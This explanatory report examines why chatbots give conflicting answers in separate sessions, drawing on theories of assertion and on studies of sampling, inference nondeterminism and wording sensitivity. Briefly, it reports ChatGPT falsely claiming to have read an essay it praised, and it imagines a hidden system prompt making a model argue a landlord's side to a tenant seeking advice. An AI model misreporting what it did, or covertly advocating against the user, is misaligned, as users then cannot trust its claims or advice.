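# When a chatbot gives incompatible answers in different sessions: one speaker contradicting itself, or separate speakers?

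## What is being asked when a chatbot gives two answers?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned how text tends to continue from a very large amount of it. A chatbot does not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose two people rent flats under the same standard lease. Each pastes the lease into the same chatbot and asks, "Can I end this lease early without paying a penalty?" One gets a yes and the other a no, and each answer cites a clause that seems to support it. When they compare answers, they may wonder whether the chatbot contradicted itself or whether they had, in effect, consulted two advisers who disagree.

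Something similar happened to two colleagues on a software project, one of whom described it in March 2026. They were using OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to OpenAI's models, and wanted to know whether they could get more accurate results by changing the request to make the model reason more. One asked ChatGPT and got a no, while the other asked ChatGPT essentially the same question and got a yes, with advice to use an interface called the Responses API.

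Factors other than chance could also have made those two conversations differ. The wording was close but probably not identical. ChatGPT lets users store custom instructions about who they are and how they want it to respond, and the two colleagues may have stored different ones. Either conversation may have contained earlier messages. Other differences may have been hidden from users, such as which model the service chose, what hidden instructions the model received and which tools it could use. The colleague who described the case could not say which of these mattered.

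### The parts of a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Given the lease and the question, the model might assign "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4 (these numbers are invented), so two runs can differ at a single word. Each run then continues from the word that was picked, so the sentences that follow tend to support it. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and their runs can start to differ earlier, in a step that the user may never read.

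The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and are the same in every conversation with that model. They also depend on the text the model is given. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the company's instructions on matters such as tone and tool use, and continues with what the user has typed.

A session is one conversation that starts with an empty history and shares no memory with any other. Some products can carry notes from old conversations into new ones, but in this report that feature is always off, so nothing in the first tenant's session can affect the second's.

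People also often use "the chatbot" to mean a persona or a product. A persona is the recognisable character in which a model answers, typically the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. The same weights can produce other characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model could count as a mind, takes seriously the idea that a mind goes with a persona rather than with a whole conversation. A product is the named service that a company offers, including the model, instructions, tools and interface. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI can replace the model inside it without changing the name.

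So when one of the tenants complains that "it" said yes to one of them and no to the other, "it" could mean the conversation, the weights, the persona, or the product with the company behind it. If "it" means the conversation, the complaint is false, because there were two conversations. The complaint may be true on the other readings, provided that the thing "it" refers to can say anything.

### Inconsistency, disagreement and self-contradiction

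People confuse three claims about a pair of answers like the tenants'. The weakest is that two sentences are inconsistent, meaning that they cannot both be true. "This tenant can leave early without penalty" and "This tenant cannot leave early without penalty" are inconsistent no matter who produced them, or whether anyone did. Divergent answers are inconsistent answers to the same question from different sessions.

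Even this weak claim takes some checking. "Yes, if you give two months' notice" and "No, unless you give two months' notice" sound opposed but can both be true. The colleagues' two answers about the API might also both be true, if the no concerned only the kind of request they were already sending and the yes concerned a different interface. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, raises the possibility that several answers are viable when a question is open to several legal approaches. But two answers can each be defensible without both being true. A good lawyer might argue either side of the lease, but the tenant still either owes the penalty or doesn't. To keep the example simple, we can suppose that the lease settles the matter and that one answer is plainly wrong.

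Disagreement requires two speakers, one of whom asserts what the other denies, so inconsistent sentences alone are not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert something is to claim that it is the case, and a person can utter a sentence without doing that. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but does not claim that it is. An assertion also makes the speaker answerable. Marsili (2024) describes part of this as accountability, meaning that the speaker takes responsibility for the claim being true and is open to criticism if it is false. The speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim if someone challenges it and to accept what follows from it, or else to withdraw it. Withdrawing it is called retraction, and the entity that has the commitment is called its bearer.

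A speaker contradicts itself when it is committed to two incompatible answers at once. If a letting agent says yes on Monday, rereads the lease, and says on Tuesday "I was wrong, you can't", she has changed her mind but not contradicted herself, because she retracted the first answer. If she says yes to one tenant and no to another and stands by both answers, she has contradicted herself, even if neither tenant ever finds out. Self-contradiction is the only one of the three claims that requires a single speaker, so it is the only one that depends on what "it" refers to. We can't tell from a list of the sessions' answers whether a speaker contradicted itself, because "the first session gave a yes" and "the second session gave a no" can both be true. Someone would also have to show that the same speaker is committed to both answers.

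Panels of the US federal appeals courts usually have three judges, who sometimes split two to one in hard cases. The majority and the dissent then contradict each other, but no judge has contradicted himself or herself. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned 500 such split decisions into short questions with the names changed, and put each question to three leading models of 2024 20 times in identical words. On some of the questions, each model found for one party in some runs and for the other party in the rest, even though they had set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found none of the analysis unsound, since the answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

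That makes the 20 runs look rather like a large bench of judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, however, compare the models to one judge, James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed after he decided a child custody case by tossing a coin. The comparison illustrates the role of chance, but it does not show that the models contradict themselves. Shull's fault was deciding by chance, which a judge can do without ever issuing a second, opposite ruling. Opposite verdicts from a model are evidence that chance affected them, but they do not show whether one speaker gave them or several.

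The two answers may also have come from no speaker at all, since philosophers dispute whether chatbots make assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists many authors who hold that they do, and contrasts them with Bernard Williams, who had earlier tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If chatbots neither decide nor believe, they seem unable to assert anything. The paper replies that this objection misses the central issue, because a defender of chatbot assertion could grant that language models will never decide, believe or intend anything. If the doubters are nevertheless right, the tenants have two inconsistent texts but no speaker who contradicted themselves or anyone else.

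### Four test cases

Whether two answers come from one speaker or from separate speakers may depend on how the answers were produced. Four cases cover the main ways this happens.

- Case A: two people open fresh sessions, enter identical prompts and get opposite answers. The lease example is a Case A.
- Case B: two people open fresh sessions and ask the same question in different words. The second tenant might write, "Am I allowed to move out before the term is up without owing a penalty?" The answers are again opposite.
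- Case C: one tenant asks the question, gets a yes, presses the "regenerate" button and gets a no in its place.
- Case D: one tenant gets a yes, goes on to ask about the deposit, and a few messages later asks about early termination again. This time the answer is no, although the tenant has added no new information and the chatbot does not take back the yes.

Case A also occurs outside law and in models newer than those of 2024. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten answers from each of several recent models to each of 270 questions about computer security and privacy. One question was whether HTTPS, the protocol most websites use for secure connections, makes a site safe. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees two things, encryption and validation of the site's domain. In another, it stressed that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Other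 differences were milder. Two answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 about file permissions on Linux agreed on the defaults, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. That is closer to one answer being more specific than the other, and it would not count as a Case A.

In Case B the divergence has a possible excuse, because the model received two different texts. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of two people preparing for the same job interview. One asks which common data structures to review, the other asks which data structures to prepare for coding interviews, and the chatbot may give them different lists. A human adviser could also hear a difference between the two phrasings. But if the change in wording doesn't affect the question, as with the lease, the excuse is weak. The colleagues'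 API case is closest to Case B but not a clean instance of it, since much besides the wording may have differed.

In Case C, one user gets both answers in the same conversation, and everything up to the question is common to both. But the software generates the second answer from the text as it stood before the first, so neither answer is part of the text used to produce the other. In that respect, the two answers are as isolated from each other as those in Case A.

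Case D is the control. When the model produces the no, the earlier yes is part of the text it is working from, and the user has every reason to expect the later answer to take account of the earlier one. If a chatbot can contradict itself at all, it does so here, so an account of the speaker that finds no contradiction in Case D needs a good explanation. One possible explanation is that the persona changed partway through the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* considers a view on which such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. In Case D as described, though, the same assistant answers throughout.

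### What depends on the verdict

Suppose the first tenant relied on the yes, moved out and was billed for the penalty. She might want to hold someone to the answer. If the speaker was the conversation, it ended weeks ago, and the session that answered no can't retract the yes because it didn't give it. If the speaker was the product or its company, one party told two customers opposite things, and she has somewhere to take her complaint. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations* warns that a bank whose disclosures vary with a customer's phrasing risks breaching its legal duties, and cites a British Columbia tribunal that found liability for a chatbot's misstatement. But the law can make a company pay for a false statement without deciding who, in the philosophical sense, asserted it.

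Whether the answers came from one speaker or two also affects how we judge their honesty. A letting agent who tells one tenant yes and another no, and stands by both answers, is either deceiving one of them or not paying attention, whereas two agents who give those answers may both be sincere. With chatbots, deliberate deception is often the wrong charge. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations (plausible but false output), attributes them to the way these models predict likely words, with no intent to deceive. *The Polite Liar* (2025) instead criticizes a model for presenting itself as being in a position to know something when it isn't, as when it states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. That criticism applies to a single answer, even if every other session gives the same time. A second, conflicting answer makes the fault worse only if the same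 speaker gave both, because that speaker would then have claimed to be in a position to know two things that cannot both be true.

Whether one speaker or two gave the answers also affects how far to trust them. One of the tenants' answers is wrong either way. With two advisers, the mistake is mainly a reason to doubt the one who made it, but with a single adviser it is a reason to doubt everything else that adviser has said, including the correct answer about the lease. Agreement raises the same problem, since a second yes might be a second opinion or only the first one repeated. A user who has seen only one answer may have no sign of a problem, since both of the contradictory answers in the HTTPS example scored 9 or higher for quality.

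## Why do separate sessions give different answers, and how often?

In Case A the two tenants type the same words, so the difference in their answers comes from something they can't see. The most familiar cause is sampling, and simple arithmetic shows how much divergence it produces.

### Sampling and temperature

Suppose the answer to the lease question comes down to one token, "Yes" or "No", and the model gives "Yes" a probability p. Two sessions draw independently. The first can draw a yes and the second a no, with probability p(1 − p), or the reverse can happen, with the same probability. The chance that the two sessions disagree is therefore

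2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.7 this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the tenants get opposite answers 42% of the time even though yes is clearly more likely than no. At p = 0.95 it is 0.095, or nearly one pair in ten. The maximum is 0.5, when yes and no are equally likely. The formula also applies to Case C, because the regenerate button draws again from the same probabilities, but not to Case D, where the earlier yes changes the probabilities for the later answer.

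If a million people ask the question and p is 0.95, about 50,000 of them get a no, and the chance that all million get the same answer is less than one in 10 to the power of 22,000. Even if the model gives "No" only once in 100,000 draws, about ten users get a no, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 22,000. With enough users, some will get a different answer unless the probability of the usual one is exactly 1.

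Developers can change p by adjusting the temperature, without retraining the model. A language model first computes a score for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula: if token i has the score yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is e^(yᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. At T = 1 the scores are unchanged. At T = 0.5 every score doubles, which is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) is about 0.84. The chance that two sessions disagree falls from 42% to about 26%. If p starts at 0.95, that chance falls from 9.5% to about 0.5%. Two equally likely answers remain equally likely at any temperature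 above zero.

Real answers seldom depend on one token, and when they don't, lowering the temperature can change which answer is more likely. To take invented numbers, suppose the reply can open with "Yes" (probability 0.35), "You can" (0.25) or "No" (0.40). The two affirmative openings together have a 60% chance. Halving the temperature squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers the total for yes to about 54%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the single likeliest token, so the answer is no in every session. A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable, but the repeated answer may be one that would have appeared less than half the time at the original temperature.

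Users often cannot set the temperature. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme note that OpenAI fixed it at 1 for o1, its first reasoning model. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users cannot set it for GPT-5 either.

### What remains at temperature zero

Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draw. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) compared programs that ChatGPT wrote at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Lower temperatures gave more similar programs, but some still differed at zero, and researchers at the time did not agree on why.

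Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every token. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when the scores are almost equal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that continues with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another, after which each run builds on a different text.

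*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of the additions between sessions to the number of requests that the server handles together. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a tenant's answer can depend on how many strangers are using the service at that moment, even though none of their text reaches her session. For language models, the article rejects the common explanation that graphics chips work on many pieces of a sum in parallel and the pieces finish in an unpredictable order. Its author, Horace He, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip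 and got exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, the model produced 1,000 identical texts.

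That first split did not produce divergent answers in this report's sense, because Queens is part of New York City and both birthplaces are true. Counting distinct texts measures how often sessions differ, which is considerably more often than they contradict each other.

Hardware can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The outputs differed between combinations, and rounding could swap the ranking of the two most likely tokens at the point where two runs diverged. A company that runs one model on several kinds of machine would therefore get some different outputs even if every batch were the same size.

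### How often identical prompts get opposite answers

Atil and colleagues gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero and with the other settings as deterministic as possible. Multiple choice makes it easy to distinguish a change of answer from a change of wording. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times on 99.6% of logic puzzles about the order of three objects, but repeated its exact wording all ten times on only 36.8%. Under the same conditions, it chose the same option all ten times on only half of the college mathematics questions, and didn't repeat its exact wording all ten times on any of them. Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs.

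They also ran a small model, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual methods for speeding up a busy service, and its output was the same every time. That fits the batch explanation Thinking Machines later gave. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie between possible tokens to be resolved differently.

The legal questions of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme are closer to the tenants' situation. Over 20 identical calls at temperature zero, Claude 3.5 gave answers favoring each party at least once on 10.6% of the 500 questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 calls went the other way, and GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with 19-to-1 splits. On such a question, p is about 0.95, and two users would get opposite answers about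 one time in ten. So the 43% for GPT-4o is the share of questions on which some pair of users could get opposite answers, and the chance that a given pair would is considerably lower.

A sample of 20 calls can also make an unstable question look stable. If the true p is 0.95, there is a 36% chance that all 20 calls give the same answer. If the rarer answer has a probability of only 1%, that chance rises to 82%.

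Most of the instability was specific to the particular model. Human judges had split on every one of these cases, but if the difficulty of the law were the main cause, the three models should have been unstable on largely the same questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance if each model's instability were unrelated to the others'.

Results for newer models look much better, partly because the questions are easier. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) that earlier work blamed models for variation that had innocent causes. A question may be ambiguous, so different runs answer different readings of it, or the model may have no preference but be forced to choose. Their example is an experiment that made models choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral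 option to such comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious right answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. They put each question 20 times, mostly at default settings, to 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Models could answer in their own words, and a model that declined to answer all 20 times counted as perfectly consistent. One of the 16, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted all the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

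To measure how evenly the rest were split, they used entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions: 1 if all the answers agree, about 1.2 for a split of 19 to 1, and 2 for an even split. The average for the 16 models was about 1.06. That is low, but these questions were supposed to rule out opposite answers, and even the most consistent model split on about one in 17. The sorting was also imperfect. When the same answers were reordered, the judge's verdict on whether they took one position or several stayed the same 92% of the time.

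We can't tell from the legal study and this one whether newer models diverge less than older ones, because the legal team looked for hard questions and this team looked for clear ones. The lease question, as the last section set it up, has a definite answer in the contract, which would place it nearer the clear end. But a chatbot still has to read several clauses correctly to find that answer, which it doesn't have to do for the question about driving after four beers.

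A steady overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications* had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements in three identical runs. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

### Wording and format

In Case B the tenants ask the same question in different words, so the model computes different probabilities for the two texts before any sampling. If the model answers yes with probability p to the first wording and q to the second, the chance of opposite answers is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When q equals p, this reduces to the formula for Case A. When p and q are far apart, the chance can be much higher than one half.

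Researchers have known about this for years. Graham and colleagues recount that Elazar and others tested in 2021 whether factual answers stay the same when a question is rephrased, and that Moore and others did the same for questions about values in 2024. Also in 2024, Röttger and others found that a model's answers to political questionnaires were unstable, and changed again when the model could answer in its own words. Sclar and others showed that year that answers can shift when only the formatting of a prompt changes. Later models still have the problem. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes that a different template or a small spelling error can change an output, and that the mechanism remains poorly understood.

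Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 near-identical wordings for each person and as little randomness as the settings allowed. Some wordings said "day" instead of "date", and some left the first letter uncapitalised. They measured consistency as the probability that two answers drawn at random from the 32 were the same. The most consistent model, GPT-4, averaged 70.5%, so two people who chose different wordings would have received different dates about three times in ten. Across the models, answers about famous people were much more consistent than answers about obscure ones.

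A more recent study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), separates the effect of wording from the effect of repetition. Four models judged 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models ran at a temperature of 0.4 and chose one of five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault, that the other party was, or that nobody was. They judged each original post three times, then judged versions that another model had edited with instructions to keep the conflict the same. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. A separate test kept the story the same but moved the instructions to the model from the user's message to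 the system prompt.

| Model | Three identical runs did not all agree | Verdict changed after a surface edit | Verdict changed after a point-of-view edit | Verdict changed after instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |

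Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface edits as no worse than noise, since the average effect (7.5%) is below the average disagreement between repeated runs (8.3%). That holds for Qwen and DeepSeek, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after surface edits nearly twice as often as its repeated runs disagreed. The comparison also understates the edits' effect relative to noise, because a dispute counted as noisy if any of three runs differed, whereas each edit had only one chance to change the verdict. So even trivial edits probably had some effect of their own on GPT-4.1.

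The point-of-view results leave less doubt. All four models changed their verdicts far more often than repetition can explain, and two human reviewers who checked 100 of the edited stories agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. Some of the changes can still be defended, because a reader might reasonably trust an interested party's first-person account of a quarrel less than a neutral one. That defense doesn't apply to the lease question, because the contract's terms are the same whoever asks.

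Some changes of verdict still left the narrator to blame, such as a change from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault." Across all the edits to the stories, including some that added persuasive remarks, 58% of the changes switched the narrator between blamed and cleared. In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but three blamed him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

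The figures for moved instructions come from only 100 disputes per model. The sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so verdicts that blame everyone or nobody were more common in it than on the forum. Those verdicts change most easily, so the rates in the last column are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of posts.

### Near-ties and wording-dependent answers

Of the four models, GPT-4.1 varied its answers least when questions were repeated and most when its instructions changed. This can happen because two different patterns can produce the same mix of yes and no answers.

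Suppose model X answers yes to the lease question with probability 0.5 however the user words it. Model Y answers yes with probability 0.95 to "Can I end this lease early?" and 0.05 to "Am I allowed to move out before the term is up?" If half of the users choose each wording, both models answer yes half of the time, so you can't distinguish them by tallying the answers. Two users who ask X get different answers 50% of the time, whether or not they use the same wording. Two users who ask Y get different answers 9.5% of the time if they use the same wording and 90.5% of the time if they don't (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

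*Brittlebench* (2026), a method for testing how well models withstand changes to a prompt, separates these effects using the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. It divides the variation in a model's results into parts due to question difficulty, the prompt and repetition. For a single yes-or-no question, only the last two remain. If two users each choose a wording at random, the chance that they disagree is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the wordings, plus twice the variance of p between wordings. This is 0.5 + 0 for X and 0.095 + 0.405 for Y. Both total 0.5, but X's disagreement comes entirely from chance and Y's comes mostly from wording.

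Experimenters can measure the two parts separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this by repeating one wording with ten different random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws) and running 30 wordings at temperature zero. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found something like model Y in scientific work. It gave models a fixed table of gene measurements and asked for the 20 most important genes, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Each prompt could produce almost the same list every time, yet for some models the lists from the two prompts barely overlapped. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference between the lists may have been reasonable.

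Near-ties and sensitivity to wording often occur together, because a small change in wording can switch the answer when two answers are almost equally likely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdict on a dispute was about twice as likely to change after an edit if its repeated verdicts varied widely than if they hardly varied. But in 37.9% of disputes, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits and changed with the point of view, which is closer to Y than to X.

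A user can't tell from a single session which kind of model she is using. Regenerating the answer would often expose X as unreliable, but it would usually make Y look reliable, because every new answer would respond to the same wording.

### Differences that users cannot see

The model may receive different text even when two users type the same words, because a company can change the system prompt between sessions or give different versions to different customers. This could change many answers. In the test of moved instructions, putting the same instructions in a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts on average, and a real change to the system prompt usually alters the content as well.

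Custom instructions work in the same way. If one tenant has told the chatbot that she is a solicitor and the other has asked for short, confident answers, each instruction is part of the text the model uses to compute its probabilities. Earlier messages in a session can matter even when they are about something else. In tests on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, first asking for a short story made the model more likely to agree with statements of rule-based ethics. Graham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Trhlik and others, which found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing.

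Search adds text that nobody in the conversation wrote. If the product looks up tenancy law before it answers, one session may retrieve a government page and the other a landlord's blog. The two answers can then conflict even if the model handles each source correctly, much as two clerks with different files might disagree. Setting the temperature to zero would not remove this kind of conflict.

A service may also send two requests to different models (routing), for example by using a cheaper model for questions that look easy. The sessions then don't even have the same weights. Studies of different companies' models give some idea of the possible effect. Pairs of models agreed 70% to 79% of the time on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions, and 63% to 77% of the time on the Reddit disputes. Two models from one company may well agree more often, because their training has more in common.

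Users sometimes can't tell which of these causes is responsible, as with the two colleagues who asked about OpenAI's API. The controlled studies avoid most of this problem by sending requests directly to a named model through an API. Their rates for identical prompts therefore leave out some of the causes that affect users of the finished product.

### What reduces divergence, and how much remains

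Batch-invariant kernels remove the numerical differences due to server load, but they are slower. In a test with a small model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a faster method, found that a single request for deterministic output forced a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the number of tokens produced per second by 56%. It suggests that this slowdown may be why companies have largely kept deterministic output for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic output, and that DeepSeek-V4 uses it for debugging and reproducible training. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the kernels are not enough on their own, because the software that schedules requests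 and stores earlier computations must also give them the same input each time.

Storing numbers with more digits is a simpler remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism* recommends 32-bit numbers over the more common 16-bit formats. According to *CoRun*, doing the sums at higher precision makes such differences rarer but does not eliminate them.

Fully deterministic software at temperature zero would eliminate Case A, provided that the two sessions received the same text. It would eliminate Case C too, since the regenerate button would return the same answer every time, but it would not affect Case B. It could also make a weak answer look firm. A model that gave yes a probability of 0.51 and no a probability of 0.49 would answer yes to everyone who used that wording, and a slight rewording might change all those answers to no.

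Reasoning before answering seems to make answers somewhat more consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested o1 on 50 of their questions and found it unstable on 28%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o on the full set, even though o1 ran at a temperature of 1. With only 50 questions, the margin of error was 12 points either way, and they could not tell whether reasoning produced the improvement. Longer reasoning gives two runs more places to diverge, but they can still reach the same conclusion by different routes.

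Van Nuenen and Sachdeva saw little benefit on moral questions. They tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on 1,200 original and edited posts with three arrangements of the instructions, and the verdicts changed 19.4% of the time. When a model rechecked its conclusion under all three arrangements, the verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it rechecked under none. Rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement. When one model rechecked its verdict on a dispute, the others usually did too, which suggests that hard disputes led to both the rechecking and the changes.

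Training can make a model more or less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow sets of examples, such as insecure computer code. The insecure-code version averaged about 2.4 effective positions per question and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. It also became worse at arithmetic, so part of the damage may have been a general loss of ability. Rewriting the examples to include more reasoning made the answers more consistent, but not as consistent as the original model's. Mixing in ordinary data restored the original consistency in two other versions, which had been trained on politically slanted economics answers. The team ran only a few such trials.

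Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a question. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations*, the source of the job-interview example, uses group relative policy optimization, in which the model produces a group of answers and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the score depends on agreement between wordings, training can push Y's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 towards a common value. But agreement on its own does not favour the correct answer. If the lease charges a penalty for leaving early and the common value is close to 1, the model will wrongly tell both tenants yes, and comparing their answers will no longer reveal the mistake.

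## What does it take for a speaker to contradict itself?

The rates in the last section count pairs of answers that conflict. For such a pair to be a case of one speaker contradicting itself, four things have to be true:

- The two answers express propositions that cannot both be true. (A proposition is what a sentence claims, whatever words express it.)
- Both answers are assertions.
- One bearer made both assertions.
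- The first assertion still stands when the bearer makes the second.

Whether two sentences meet these conditions can depend on who says them. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) used pairs such as "I have been a nurse since the start of the year" and "I am a kindergarten teacher". This sounds like a contradiction if one speaker says both sentences, but not if two speakers say one each. They checked whether DialoGPT, a small dialogue model of the time, gave the second sentence a lower probability when nothing marked a change of speaker. It did so for 59% of 4,041 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

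The example is imperfect because a person could hold both jobs. Also, "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so the two introductions express different propositions when they come from different speakers, and they don't conflict. But two speakers who give opposite answers about the lease do disagree, because whether the contract lets a tenant leave early without a penalty doesn't depend on who is speaking.

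### Conflicts that are not contradictions

Many pairs of different answers don't contradict each other, whether they come from one speaker or two. If a user asks for a number between 1 and 100, one session may give 37 and another 62. Neither answer claims anything, so neither is true or false. A forced choice between options the model has no reason to rank may be equally arbitrary, even if it looks like a claim.

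Contradictions are harder to identify in matters of taste. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT called an essay by Amanda Guinzburg "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Words like "stunning" normally express the speaker's own judgement of something she has seen or read. If another session had called the essay dull, perhaps neither would have got any fact about the essay wrong. Philosophers dispute this, so it is safer to leave taste out of the test cases. ChatGPT also claimed to have read every word Guinzburg sent, and that factual claim was false.

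Opposing arguments written on request don't count as self-contradiction, because nobody asserts them. If a user asks for the best case that the lease allows early termination and then for the landlord's reply, she will get opposite conclusions, as she would from a barrister practising both sides. The same is true of role-play. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that false statements worry people less when the prompt asked for a short piece of fiction.

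But it matters who knows about the commission. If a letting company's hidden system prompt told the model to argue the landlord's side, a tenant who asked for advice would take the answer as advice, and she would be right to treat it as an assertion because nobody had told her otherwise.

Some answers differ because the truth depends on who is asking. In the United States, members of the armed forces can often end a lease early when they receive certain orders, so a chatbot may be right to tell a soldier yes and a civilian no. In the earlier lease example, "you" also refers to a different tenant in each answer, but the answers still conflict because both tenants signed the same terms and nothing about either tenant changes what those terms allow. One answer implies that the contract lets a tenant leave without a penalty, and the other implies that it doesn't.

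### Whose record the answers go on

Suppose a pair passes those checks. Theories of assertion then differ on what makes it one speaker's contradiction.

Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) sets out rules for formal dialogues in which each participant has a commitment store, a public record of what that participant has said and not withdrawn. A statement goes into the store whether or not the participant believes it, and she can remove it by declaring that she is no longer committed to it. A participant can demand that another resolve a conflict only when the other's store contains both a statement and its denial, and the other must then give one of them up.

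In Case D, the chatbot's store contains both the yes and the no, so the tenant can demand a resolution. Case A has two dialogues, each with its own stores and only one of the answers. Neither tenant can therefore demand a resolution, even if we assume that a single speaker took part in both dialogues.

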